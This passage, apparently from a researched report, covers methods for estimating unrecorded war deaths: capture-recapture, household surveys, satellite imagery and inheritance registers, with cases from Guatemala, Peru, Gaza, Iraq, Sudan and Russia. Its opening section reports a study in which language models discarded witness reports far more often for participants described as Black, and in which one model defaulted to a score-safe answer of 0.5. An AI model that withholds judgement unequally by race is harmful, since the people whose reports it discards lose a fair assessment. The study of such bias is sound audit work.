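If 70% of the red urn's chips are red and the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, the multiplier is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If the reporter is truthful only half the time ($q = 0.5$), the multiplier is exactly 1 and the report changes nothing. A model that answers 0.5 has therefore discarded the report. This is much harsher than mild distrust, because it treats the participant's reports as equally likely to be true or false.

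Arnold and colleagues ran ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models for 6,600 sessions and varied only the description of the participant. Many answers were exactly 0.5, and almost all the rest were above 0.6, which suggests that the models first decided whether to assess the participant at all. The racial gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort, which gave no weight to 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% of those from participants described as white.

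| GPT-5.6 Luna, high reasoning effort | Described as Black | Described as white |
|---|---|---|
| Reports given no weight | 46% | 9% |
| Average trust in the other reports | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Average trust in all reports | 0.69 | 0.78 |

An audit that leaves out the discarded reports would conclude that the model slightly favours Black participants. Including them reveals the gap in average trust that discarding causes, but an average can still hide unequal discarding. Average trust was 0.77 for both a Black and a white male professor, although the model discarded 27% of the Black professor's reports and 10% of the white professor's, because trust in the remaining reports was higher for the Black professor. An auditor therefore has to count the discarded reports separately.

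Opus 5 never discarded a report, Haiku 4.5 discarded about three quarters of reports from Black and white participants alike, and the larger OpenAI model discarded more reports from white participants than from Black participants. Irrelevant details, such as being left-handed, also raised the discard rate. In Spanish, the OpenAI models cited identity as a reason for discarding reports from people described as *afrodescendiente*, but never for those described as *negro*, so their stated reasons depended on the word as well as the group.

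Two obvious instructions made GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort discard more reports. When the prompt warned that reports "are not always accurate", the model's trust in the reports it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but the share it discarded rose from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants. When the prompt told the model to treat the participant's description as irrelevant, it discarded between 63% and 93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description. The models' most common explanation for an answer of 0.5 was that they had no track record for the participant. A warning gives a model another reason to withhold judgement but does not help it judge better.

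Arnold and colleagues then had models play twelve rounds with the same participant and scored each stated reliability $q$ as $1-(q-t)^2$, where $t$ is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. When Luna was scored but never learned which reports were true, it stated 0.5 in all twelve rounds. Luna may have been playing safe, because stating 0.5 scores 0.75 every time, while stating 0.8 averages 0.84 if the participant is truthful 80% of the time but only 0.66 if the participant is truthful half the time.

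When Luna was shown the participant's chip after each round, it at first withheld trust from everyone, but its average trust then rose from 0.51 to 0.76. It roughly followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of true reports and two to the total. Nine true reports out of eleven, for example, give an estimate of 10/13, or 0.77. In four of the five configurations that Arnold and colleagues tested this way, trust in Black and white participants differed by less than 0.02 by the last rounds.

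An analyst who reads witness reports rarely learns the truth quickly, and a source that was accurate in the past may be less accurate in a worse month. But investigators later confirm or disprove some reports, so the analyst could keep a tally for each source. The prompt could include that tally, for example "nine of this monitor's eleven checked reports were accurate", instead of a general warning about unreliable reports. Arnold and colleagues didn't test this on reports of violence. The tally could also include only reports that somebody was able to check, which may exclude most reports from places that investigators can't reach.

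## Estimating unrecorded deaths from overlapping lists

A model can't count deaths that nobody reported, even if it reads every report and weighs each one fairly. But in most wars several organisations collect the names of the dead, and the overlap between their lists helps to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, or multiple systems estimation when there are several lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. According to *Counting the uncounted* (Hjort, 2026), the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many young plaice were migrating into the Limfjord.

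### Two lists

Suppose an army has been killing people in a province. A church project has listed 600 of the dead, and a lawyers' group, working separately, has listed 500. The two lists share 300 names, so the lawyers have found half of the people on the church's list. If the church's list is a fair sample of the dead, the lawyers have also found about half of all the dead, and since they have 500 names, the total is about 1,000. The lists contain 800 different names between them, so about 200 people are on neither.

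In general, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of the two lists, $m$ the number of names on both, and $N$ the unknown total. The second list's share of the first list should equal its share of all the dead:

$$\frac{m}{n_1} = \frac{n_2}{N} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

With the figures above, 600 × 500 ÷ 300 = 1,000.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, set out the four assumptions behind this formula. The population must be closed, which here means that both lists draw on the same set of deaths, so the analyst has to drop records from outside the area and dates the lists share. Matching must be correct, so that two records are counted as one person only if they belong to the same person. The lists must be independent, so that appearing on one doesn't change a person's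 chance of appearing on the other. And everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, though that chance can differ between lists, as with the 60% and 50% above.

The formula also needs the lists to overlap. If they don't, as with two lists from Iran in January 2026, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

### Unequal chances

In a war, people never have equal chances of appearing on a list of deaths. *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) concludes, from conversations with victims' communities and activists who document abuses, that these chances depend most on whether survivors trust the interviewers and whether the interviewers can reach them. Communities also tend to know adults better than children, so a child's death is less likely to be listed.

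Suppose an army kills 1,000 people, half in towns and half in remote villages. Two groups independently list the dead. Each town victim has a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and each village victim has a 10% chance.

| | Towns | Villages | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Names on each list | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Names on both lists | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Different names recorded | 495 | 95 | 590 |
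| Estimate from the formula | 500 | 500 | 610 |

An analyst who ignores the difference between towns and villages sees two lists of 500 names with 410 in common. Each list seems to cover 82% of the dead but actually covers half. The lists overlap so much because both missed the villages. The resulting estimate is about 610 deaths, barely above the 590 names already recorded and nearly 400 too low.

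Estimating each half separately gives 500 for the towns and 500 for the villages, which adds up to the correct 1,000. Statisticians call this stratification. It works only if the records include the place of death and the analyst knows that place matters. It is also less reliable when the groups are small. The village estimate depends on just five shared names. If chance had produced three, the estimate would be 833, and if it had produced eight, 313.

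Unequal chances of being recorded do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of the lists. If the second group had found half of the dead in towns and half in villages, the lists would share 225 + 25 = 250 names, and the formula would give 500 × 500 ÷ 250 = 1,000. Chances can also vary on both lists if the reasons are unrelated. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes, in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, give the example of one organisation that favours victims who lived near its office and another that favours older victims. If age is unrelated to distance from the office, the two-list estimate is still valid.

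If the lists favour opposite kinds of victims, the estimate is too high. Suppose the first group has a 90% chance of recording a town victim and a 10% chance of recording a village victim, and the second group has the reverse. Each list again has 500 names, but they share only 90. The formula gives about 2,800 deaths, although the lists already contain 910 of the 1,000. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell describe an extreme case in *Capture-Recapture Estimation of War Deaths*, with one accurate list of Shiite victims and one of Sunni victims. Merging the lists would give the true total, while the formula would greatly overestimate it. They point out that researchers naturally look for lists that cover what the others miss, but such lists are the hardest to use in this formula.

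### Copied names and bad matches

Lists can also depend on each other because of what the organisations do. HRDAG receives successive versions of several lists of the dead in Syria. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues report that the overlap between two of the lists sometimes jumped from one version to the next because one group had started copying the other's published records. Copying helps a group make its list more complete, but it makes the estimate too low. If the lawyers in the first example copied 100 names they lacked from the church, their list would grow to 600 names with 400 shared, and the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 900. If they copied all the church's remaining names, the estimate would be 800, the number of names already recorded, which would imply that no deaths had gone unrecorded.

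A study in Guatemala found dependence in the other direction. One list came from testimonies in Catholic communities. Another came from NGOs mostly associated with the political left, which worked in communities that had supported the guerrillas. Witnesses who trusted one project tended not to talk to the other. If similar loyalties had cut the overlap in the province from 300 names to 200, the estimate would have been 1,500 instead of 1,000.

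Matching errors have a similar effect. Suppose an analyst misses 30 of the 300 people on both lists because the two groups spelled their names differently. The overlap falls to 270 and the estimate rises to about 1,110. If the analyst instead merges 30 pairs of different people with similar names, the overlap rises to 330 and the estimate falls to about 910. A 10% error in matching moves the total by roughly 10%. Such errors are likely in records of violence. Jewell and colleagues note that some projects relied on memories of deaths nearly 40 years earlier, and that names are of little help in Sikh communities, where most men are called Singh and most women Kaur. They suggest giving each doubtful match a probability, settling all the doubtful matches at random according to those probabilities, estimating the total, and repeating the process many times. The spread of the results shows how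 much the doubtful matches affect the estimate.

### Three lists

With two lists, the analyst has three counts (names on the first list only, on the second only, and on both) and three unknowns (the total and each list's coverage). The formula always fits these counts perfectly, so the analyst can't use the fit to tell a good estimate from a bad one. A third list gives seven counts, and the analyst can begin by applying the two-list formula to each pair. If the three estimates are far apart, at least two of the lists depend on each other.

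Log-linear models go further by including that dependence. Let three digits show which lists a person is on, so that $n_{110}$ is the number of people on lists A and B but not C. The unknown is $n_{000}$, the number on no list. Among the people on list C, the analyst knows who is also on A and B, and can measure how strongly those two lists go together with the ratio

$$\frac{n_{111} \times n_{001}}{n_{101} \times n_{011}}$$

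The ratio is 1 if A and B are independent among these people and larger than 1 if they tend to include the same ones. Among the people who are not on list C, the same ratio is $(n_{110} \times n_{000}) / (n_{100} \times n_{010})$, which contains the unknown. The models assume that the two ratios are equal, so that A and B go together equally strongly whether or not a person is on C. Solving for the unknown gives

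$$n_{000} = \frac{n_{100} \times n_{010} \times n_{001} \times n_{111}}{n_{110} \times n_{101} \times n_{011}}$$

This is a weaker assumption than independence, since any two lists can now depend on each other. The table shows the result of adding a third list to the town and village example, with the same chances as the other two, when the analyst does not know who died where. Town victims have a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and village victims have a 10% chance in one case and a 5% chance in the other.

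| | Village chance 10% | Village chance 5% |
|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 365 | 365 |
| On two lists (for each pair) | 45 | 42 |
| On one list (for each list) | 45 | 27 |
| Different names recorded | 635 | 571 |
| On no list, in truth | 365 | 429 |
| On no list, by the formula | 365 | about 100 |

In the first column, the three-list formula gives the correct total of 1,000, where the two-list formula gave 610. But it is correct only because 90% and 10% are equally far from 50%. In the second column, the three-list formula gives about 670 and misses a third of the dead. It still reproduces all seven visible counts exactly, so an analyst would have no sign of the error.

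### The people on no list

Counts from Guatemala show how much can depend on this assumption. Hjort re-analysed three lists naming people killed there between 1978 and 1995, from the Catholic Church's historical memory project (REMHI), the truth commission (CEH) and the NGO coalition (CIIDH).

| On these lists | People |
|---|---|
| REMHI only | 15,955 |
| CEH only | 19,663 |
| CIIDH only | 6,317 |
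| REMHI and CEH | 3,943 |
| REMHI and CIIDH | 634 |
| CEH and CIIDH | 898 |
| All three | 393 |
| Total recorded | 47,803 |

A model that treats the lists as independent estimates the total at 138,576, but it predicts only 224 people on all three lists, when there were 393. Hjort therefore tried models that adjust two of the eight combinations and leave the rest as they would be under independence. The best of the 28 such models estimates the total at 127,314, with a 95% interval from 124,341 to 130,415, and predicts each of the seven observed counts to within about 50 people.

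In that model, REMHI and CEH are independent among people missing from the CIIDH list. The number of people on no list is therefore about 15,955 × 19,663 ÷ 3,943, or 80,000. But among people on the CIIDH list, REMHI and CEH are strongly associated, with an odds ratio of 4.4. The three-list formula uses the same odds ratio for people missing from the CIIDH list, which gives about 347,000 people on no list and a total of about 395,000. This total is about three times the first model's, and the only reason is the different assumption about how REMHI and CEH are related among people missing from the CIIDH list.

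The 47,803 names can't settle that. The higher figure is probably far too high, because these counts combine regions and years in which the projects had very different reach, and that alone can make lists look strongly dependent. But this argument relies on knowledge about Guatemala that the counts don't provide. In the original analysis, Ball divided a version of the same lists into strata and estimated more than 132,000 killings from more than 54,000 documented ones. That work and later projects supported the case that the Guatemalan army had committed genocide against the Mayan population. The narrow interval around Hjort's figure covers only chance variation under one model, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

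Every version of the method must assume, in some form, that people on no list follow the same pattern as people on at least one. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues think this is less demanding than it sounds, because most people on any list are missing from others, so the lists contain a lot of information about how people get left off. Anyone rejecting the assumption would have to believe that being left off six lists is different in kind from being left off five and appearing on the sixth. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for people whom no list could have included, such as those who died in a region where none of the projects collected records. Jewell and colleagues are more sceptical and find it plausible that undiscovered deaths differ from discovered ones. Their worry seems justified, because fear or the killing of whole households can keep a death off every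 list.

 

In 2019, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues described a compromise for when some people had almost no chance of appearing on any list. The analyst estimates only the number of people whose chance of appearing on a list was above a stated level, rather than the true total. This estimate is smaller but better supported, and readers know that it leaves out the deaths least likely to be recorded.

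### Kosovo and Peru

Kosovo is the best check on the method, because researchers later compiled a nearly complete list of names. Four organisations had collected information on killings between March and June 1999, three through interviews and one through exhumations, and together they identified 4,400 victims. Ball and colleagues divided the data by region and period, allowed for dependence between pairs of lists, and estimated 10,356 deaths, with an interval from 9,002 to 12,122. The Humanitarian Law Center, which set out to name every victim, has documented 9,030 murders and 1,200 missing people for the same months. If all the missing are dead, its total of 10,230 is about 1% below the estimate. The murders alone are just above the lower end of the interval.

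Jewell and colleagues accept this as a success but call Kosovo a particularly favourable case. The four lists showed similar patterns of killing except in location, which the researchers handled by dividing the data by region. Kosovo shows that the method can work when lists largely agree, but it is weaker evidence for wars in which each list reflects its compilers' politics.

In Peru, state forces fought the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, from 1980 to 2000, and the usual estimate was about 25,000 victims. The country's truth commission collected reports of about 24,000 deaths and disappearances, of which 18,397 had enough detail to match against two other lists. Those lists added only about 6,000 people, but their overlap with the commission's list made it possible to estimate the total, including unrecorded victims, at 69,280, with an interval from 61,007 to 77,552.

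The estimate also changed the conclusion about who had done most of the killing. Human rights groups had held the state mainly responsible, and their own data supported that view. But the NGOs' and ombudsman's lists tended to miss victims of the Shining Path, and 80% of the cases attributed to the group appeared only on the commission's list. Estimating each perpetrator's victims separately gave 31,331 for the Shining Path and 20,458 for the state.

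Jewell and colleagues challenged the total by separating the victims by perpetrator and then making an estimate from each pair of the three lists. The three pairs gave 14,000, 56,000 and 99,000 deaths. The lowest figure can't be right, since the lists already contained about 24,000 names, so at least one pair must be strongly dependent. They saw no way to check with the available data whether the three-list model had dealt with that dependence properly. They called 69,280 a bold estimate and asked for a simple explanation of why it was so far above the lowest pairwise estimate.

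Manrique-Vallier and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The two smaller lists both badly under-reported the Shining Path's victims, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and an estimate from that pair alone will be too low. The models that the researchers chose most often linked the two smaller lists and treated the commission's as independent. The extra overlap explains a low figure, but the Shining Path estimate still has a weakness. Four fifths of the cases are on a single list, so the estimate depends heavily on the remaining fifth and on the commission's list being independent.

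The commission's team also compared its estimate of violent deaths in Ayacucho, the worst affected region, with census data. Excess deaths there were 30% higher, which the team took as support for its estimate. Jewell and colleagues found this unconvincing, because the ratio of excess to violent deaths has ranged from 1 to 17 in other conflicts.

Another concern is that the original researchers subdivided the regions their models fitted poorly. Choosing divisions after seeing results can steer an estimate toward the answer people expect. When Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont re-analysed the Peruvian data in 2019 with an additional source, two of them did the calculations without showing the results to the third, who proposed the subdivisions from outside knowledge alone. The re-analysis also replaced log-linear models with a method that sorts victims into hidden groups, each with its own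 chances of appearing on each list. The blinding was only partial, because the decision about which regions to subdivide still depended on how well the models fitted.

### Colombia

More lists do not necessarily make an estimate more certain. Lum and colleagues had 15 lists of killings in the Colombian department of Casanare between 1998 and 2007. Jewell and colleagues note that the two most plausible models fitted the data almost equally well but gave totals that differed by a factor of three. Even with four lists, there are 32,766 possible log-linear models, and there is no validated way to choose among the ones that fit. Lum and colleagues averaged over many models, giving more weight to those that the data supported better. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which model is right, but it can't help if all the models share a mistaken assumption about the people on no list.

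The largest project of this kind was also in Colombia. Between 2020 and 2022, HRDAG worked with the truth commission and the special court for the conflict on 112 databases from 44 organisations, containing over 12.5 million records. Gargiulo reports in *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets* that disappearances, forced recruitment, homicides and kidnappings were probably under-reported by between 40% and 55% on average. If that means about half of the victims are missing, the true number of victims would be about twice the number recorded.

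Much of the work comes before the estimate. *From disparate lists to population estimates*, which uses Colombian homicides from 1985 to 2018, divides the problem into records with too little detail to match, matched records that lack facts such as the victim's age, and victims with no record at all. Errors in handling the incomplete records carry over into the estimate of unrecorded victims.

### Gaza

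*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) applied the method during an ongoing war. It estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with an interval from 55,298 to 78,525. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the three lists came from the health ministry's identification of bodies in hospitals and morgues, an online survey in which the ministry asked people to report the deaths of relatives, and obituaries on social media.

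The official count for the same period was 37,877. According to the study, the ministry under-reported deaths by 41%, meaning that 41% of the estimated deaths were missing from the official count. The estimate is therefore 70% higher than the official count, but the Lancet's media release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, calls it 41% higher. A language model that summarised the release would repeat the mistake, and anyone who then added 41% to the official count would get about 53,400 deaths, nearly 11,000 fewer than the study's estimate.

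The three lists are unlikely to be independent, since the ministry ran two of them, and the dependence could make the estimate too high or too low. Families whose relatives are already in the hospital records have less reason to fill in the survey, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Families with working phones are more likely both to fill in the survey and to post an obituary, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted models with different dependencies and averaged their estimates.

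Dulce Rubio and colleagues re-analysed the same lists because many records lacked details such as age, and the first study had filled these in before estimating. They instead assumed that the details were missing at random, given the lists a person was on and the facts recorded for everyone. Their estimate was 59,441, with an interval of 50,708 to 68,173. They put the excess over official statistics at about 26%, but 59,441 is 57% above 37,877. The two studies' intervals overlap widely, but this is weaker support than it seems because both depend on the same three lists.

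Spagat, who wrote the critical review with the two Jewells, told the NZ Herald that the study had convinced him the real number was higher than the official one, probably substantially, but he thought it was much more uncertain than the paper conveyed. That seems fair, because the overlap between the lists is too small for the official count to be near complete, while the size of the gap depends on the choice of model. If a bomb killed a whole family and buried them under a building, they would have no hospital record and no close relative to fill in the survey or post an obituary. Deaths like these would make both estimates too low. A household survey is one way to check, since it doesn't need the lists.

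### Counting shipwrecks instead of people

All the estimates so far count people, but reports of boats sinking in the Mediterranean usually describe the shipwreck and give a number of dead, without names. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) therefore uses the incident as its unit. If each death were treated separately, a wreck with 100 dead that appears on two lists would count as 100 agreements between the lists instead of one.

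When the unit is the incident, the analyst has to estimate both how many incidents are missing and how many people died in each. Multiplying the number of missing incidents by the average death toll of the recorded ones works only if small and large incidents are equally likely to be reported. Zens and Sigman instead sorted incidents into hidden groups, each with its own typical death toll and its own chances of appearing on each list. For example, a group of small sinkings that few sources report will have many missing incidents with few deaths in each.

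Zens and Sigman took their data from the Missing Migrants Project, a UN database that recorded 1,562 deadly incidents and 25,712 deaths on the route from 2014 to 2025. The database names the sources for each incident, and they used these to make four lists, one each for international organisations, governments, NGOs and the media.

| | Recorded | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
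| Incidents | 1,562 | 2,482 | 2,170–2,952 |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 35,521 | 31,922–41,413 |

The estimated chance that an incident is reported at all rises from slightly above 60% for the smallest incidents to about 75% for the largest. The missing incidents are therefore smaller, averaging about 11 deaths on these figures, compared with 16.5 for the recorded ones. Assuming the same average for both would have given almost 41,000 deaths instead of 35,500.

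The estimates changed little when Zens and Sigman regrouped the sources into three or five lists or divided the period differently. A more serious weakness is that all four lists come from one database. If its staff stopped adding sources once they had confirmed an incident, the lists would seem to overlap less than they really did. In the two-list formula, that would make the estimate too high. But Zens and Sigman expect it to make their estimate of incidents too low, and say their estimate of deaths could be too high or too low.

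The model also can't include wrecks that nobody could have reported. The database counts people as missing when eyewitnesses say they were on board, so if a crowded boat sinks far from shore and everyone drowns, the wreck may not appear on any list. Such a wreck would be large but unrecorded, the opposite of the pattern in the recorded incidents. If there were many of them, the true number of deaths would be higher than the estimate, and could be above the top of the interval.

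## Household surveys and physical traces

A household survey can count deaths that aren't on any list, because interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask each family which of its members have died.

### From households to a total

Suppose a province had 500,000 people when a war began. Interviewers visit 1,000 households, which had 5,000 members at that point, and learn that 50 of those people have been killed. That is 1%, so they estimate 5,000 deaths in the province.

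With so few deaths, chance can shift the estimate a lot. If the 50 people died separately, the 95% interval runs from about 3,600 to 6,400. But a single strike can kill several neighbours, and interviewers save time by visiting several homes in one place. If ten strikes killed five people each, the interval widens to about 1,900 to 8,100.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct for families whom interviewers never meet. Interviewers miss households with no survivors, which makes the estimated death toll too low. Teams also stay away from fighting, and if people there died at a higher rate, the estimate is again too low. The choice of streets can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose a fifth of a city of 100,000 lives near main roads, where bombs and checkpoints have killed 5% of residents, and the rest live on back streets, where 1% have died. The city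 has lost 1,800 people. A survey of only the back streets would estimate 1,000 deaths, and a survey of only the main roads would estimate 5,000.

Fear usually lowers the estimated death toll, because a family may hide a death from whoever controls the area. Other motives can raise it. King and Mukaigawara (2025), in *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality*, add that people may shape their answers to protect their access to aid, or exaggerate to make it seem that their community has suffered more than its rivals.

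### The Gaza Mortality Survey

For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Only 58 of the households they approached refused. Each respondent first listed everyone who had lived in the home on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then said what had happened to each person. This order made it harder for respondents to include dead relatives from other households, such as cousins.

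The teams could work in only two of Gaza's five governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah. To represent the other three, they looked in shelters and tent camps for families who had fled from there. The 2,000 households had 9,729 members, of whom 393, or 4%, had died violently. Giving everyone equal weight yields an estimate of 85,200 violent deaths for the whole population. But the sample contained too many men and too many small households, so the researchers reweighted it to match data on Gaza's pre-war population. That lowered the estimate to 75,200, with an interval from 63,600 to 86,800.

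The health ministry counted about 49,090 violent deaths in the same period, 35% below the estimate. DW used a lower ministry figure of 45,650 and said the survey's total was about 40% higher, when it was 65% higher. The Lancet's release on the list study also understated the gap.

Women, children and people over 64 made up 56% of violent deaths in the survey and 54% in the ministry's data. The ministry seems to have missed many deaths, but at roughly similar rates across these groups, so its records are a better guide to the demographic makeup of the dead than to the total number.

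The survey's errors mostly point in one direction:

| Possible error | Effect on the estimate | What is known for Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody aged 16 or over survived to answer | Too low | Such families exist, but nobody knows how many |
| The north and Rafah were out of reach | Too low if people who stayed there died at a higher rate | Would add 7% to 27% in plausible scenarios |
| Families displaced into shelters within the two accessible governorates were left out | Too low if they suffered more | Size unknown |
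| All missing people counted as alive | Too low if some are dead | An estimated 12,200 people were missing |
| Families reported relatives from other homes | Too high | Households averaged 4.9 people, below the known 5.5, so probably rare |

Adding 27% would bring the toll to about 95,500, well above the top of the interval, which accounts only for sampling error. One interviewing team recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. It had worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families, and Spagat and colleagues found no sign of bad data. Without that team's data, the estimate falls to 64,100, still well above the ministry's count.

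The survey and the list study of Gaza agree that the ministry's count was between 35% and 41% too low. This is more convincing than the agreement between the two analyses of the same lists, because the survey didn't use those lists. But both methods miss families with no survivors, so their agreement provides little evidence about those deaths.

Surveys can also measure the reporting probability, as in the example of district B. The medical charity MSF (2025) asked 436 households of its Gaza staff about deaths, then looked for each one in the ministry's public database by identity number, name and date of birth. Families of medical charity staff may be better than others at getting deaths registered, in which case the measured probability would be too high for Gaza as a whole.

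### The 2006 survey of Iraq

In 2006, Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues published a survey in *The Lancet* that put excess deaths in Iraq since the 2003 invasion at about 655,000. Excess deaths are those beyond what the pre-war death rate would have produced. King and Mukaigawara note that this was up to six times higher than some other estimates. One of these, from Iraq Body Count, counted only documented violent deaths of civilians. But Burnham's team attributed about 600,000 of the excess deaths to violence, so the difference in definition explains little of the gap.

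The team had visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters and recorded about 300 violent deaths after the invasion, so each represented about 2,000 deaths in its estimate. Critics, including Michael Spagat, who later led the Gaza survey, focused on how interviewers chose streets. According to the published description, interviewers started from residential streets that crossed a main street. People there may have been more exposed to car bombs and patrols, and the critics calculated that this could have made the estimate about three times too high. Burnham's team replied that the description was incomplete and that interviewers had also included streets that didn't cross main ones. The critics' factor of three also depended on assumptions, such as how much more dangerous the sampled streets were. Detailed records of the street selection could have helped settle the dispute, but in 2009 the American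 Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham for refusing to disclose basic information about the methods.

Iraq Body Count raised a different objection. Most families had produced a death certificate when interviewers asked for one, which implied that officials had issued hundreds of thousands of certificates missing from the central statistics. Burnham's team argued that the central system had captured only a fraction of deaths even before the war.

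The strongest evidence against the estimate came from a survey that Iraq's health ministry and the World Health Organization published in 2008. It covered 9,345 households and estimated 151,000 violent deaths over the same period, with an interval from 104,000 to 223,000. The *Lancet* interval for violent deaths began at about 426,000, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, and at least one survey must have been badly biased. Defenders of the higher figure pointed out that families might have hidden killings from government interviewers, and that about a tenth of the areas were too dangerous to visit. The 2008 survey's researchers had adjusted for both problems, but with rough assumptions. Their survey had about twenty times as many clusters, so its result depended far less on a few streets. Its figure is probably closer to the truth, though it may be too low.

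### Asking about brothers and sisters

Some surveys ask respondents about their siblings as well as their households. If a bomb kills everyone in a house, a sister in another town can still report the deaths. Siblings who live elsewhere can often also report deaths in areas that interviewers can't reach. Each interview covers more people, which reduces random error.

However, the method has a selection effect, because only survivors can answer. King and Mukaigawara illustrate this with families of three siblings. Suppose half the families lost two siblings and half lost none, so a third of all siblings died. The families with no deaths have three times as many survivors, so three quarters of randomly chosen respondents come from them. Averaging the death rates in respondents' families gives one in six, half the true rate. A common correction, which leaves respondents out of the calculation,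 raises the estimate only to one in four.

The correct weight for each answer is the number of siblings divided by the number still alive. Respondents who lost two of three get a weight of 3, and those who lost none get a weight of 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 3 \times 1 \times 0}{1 \times 3 + 3 \times 1} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Weighting can't account for families in which every sibling died. King and Mukaigawara recommend estimating the number of these families from how deaths vary with the number of surviving siblings, extending that curve to zero survivors. Like the assumption about people on no list, this extrapolation can't be checked with the survey alone. If soldiers set out to kill whole families, the curve will underestimate how many families have no survivors.

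The weights also make exaggerated deaths affect the estimate much more than denied ones. Suppose 100 respondents each belong to a group of five siblings, one of whom has died. The estimated death rate is 20%. If one respondent instead falsely claims to be the only survivor of ten, the estimate rises to 25%. If one falsely reports no deaths, it falls only to 19.8%.

King and Mukaigawara propose a test that removes the most influential answers step by step and checks whether the remaining answers could have predicted them. The test flagged several clusters in a 2011 survey of Iraq as suspicious. But a real massacre can produce the same pattern, and King and Mukaigawara accept that even a report of 19 deaths among 20 siblings might be true. An analyst who trims such answers without outside evidence may be removing the worst-hit families from the data.

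### Bodies and graves seen from space

Interviewers couldn't enter El-Fasher after the Rapid Support Forces captured it in October 2025, but satellites could still photograph it. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab compared images from 26 October to 1 November and followed the sites it identified until 28 November. According to Dabanga's *Yale lab ‘confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher’* (2025), the lab found at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains, 33 of them linked to reddish patches on the ground that looked like blood. It also found at least 20 cases of burning and eight of disturbed earth.

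The lab distinguished bodies from rubbish partly because debris stayed where it was, while objects at the killing sites disappeared or were burned or buried. Middle East Eye reports that 108 of the 150 clusters had changed size and 57 had vanished by the end of the period. The lab was not certain that every patch of disturbed earth was a grave.

These observations are good evidence that mass killing took place, and roughly where and when, but there is no reliable way to convert them into a death toll. According to the Associated Press, the lab warned that the size of a mass grave isn't a guide to how many bodies it holds, because people disposing of bodies often stack them. The lab's estimate of at least 60,000 deaths would require 400 bodies per cluster if the clusters contained all the dead, so the figure depends heavily on survivors' reports and other evidence. A count from images alone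 would probably be far too low, since satellites can't see people killed indoors or bodies removed before the first picture, although objects mistaken for bodies would raise it.

Around 90 burial mounds had appeared in the Daraja Oula cemetery in the weeks before the city fell, and none appeared in the month afterwards. People still die in a besieged city, so the sudden stop suggests that their families had left or couldn't go out to bury them. From this and the lack of other civilian activity, the lab inferred that about 250,000 people had been killed, had fled or were in hiding, as reported in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025). The images can't show how many people were in each group, so the figure isn't a death toll.

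### Obituaries and inheritance cases

Russia publishes no full count of its soldiers killed in Ukraine, but the independent news outlet Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers compile a list of names from relatives' posts, local news and official statements. By early November 2026, the list had 285,023 names, according to Zoria's *The BBC has named 285,023 dead Russian soldiers* (2026). It includes only documented deaths and covers some groups of soldiers better than others. It probably under-represents men from villages, because families in cities use social media more and publish more visible obituaries, according to Mediazona's *Four years of war* (2026).

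To estimate the rest, Mediazona and another independent outlet, Meduza, used Russia's public register of inheritance cases. The register doesn't record causes of death, so they first used cases for women of the same age to predict how many there would have been for men if there had been no war. The excess cases are probably those of men killed in the war. They then used the named list to find how often a dead soldier leaves an inheritance case, and converted the excess cases into deaths. For example, if 60 of 100 named soldiers appear in the register, 600 excess cases imply 1,000 deaths.

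Anything else that raised men's deaths but not women's would make the excess too large. The conversion also goes wrong if named soldiers differ from unnamed ones. For example, if unnamed men were poorer and left property less often, the estimate would be too low. Mediazona and Meduza partly allowed for this by using separate rates for different groups, such as prisoners.

Missing soldiers were harder to count, because many families had no body and no death certificate until a court declared the man dead. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) describes 52,000 excess inheritance cases in which officials had registered the death at least 180 days late. At the usual conversion rate, these cases implied about 90,000 deaths, which, added to the 261,000 ordinary ones, made a total of about 352,000 by the end of 2025. Courts received 86,500 more claims than normal, close to the 90,000,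 but one soldier can generate several claims, and removing all possible duplicates left 61,800. Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026) acknowledges that nobody could check whether men declared dead by a court leave inheritance cases as often as the others, and that 90,000 may be too high.

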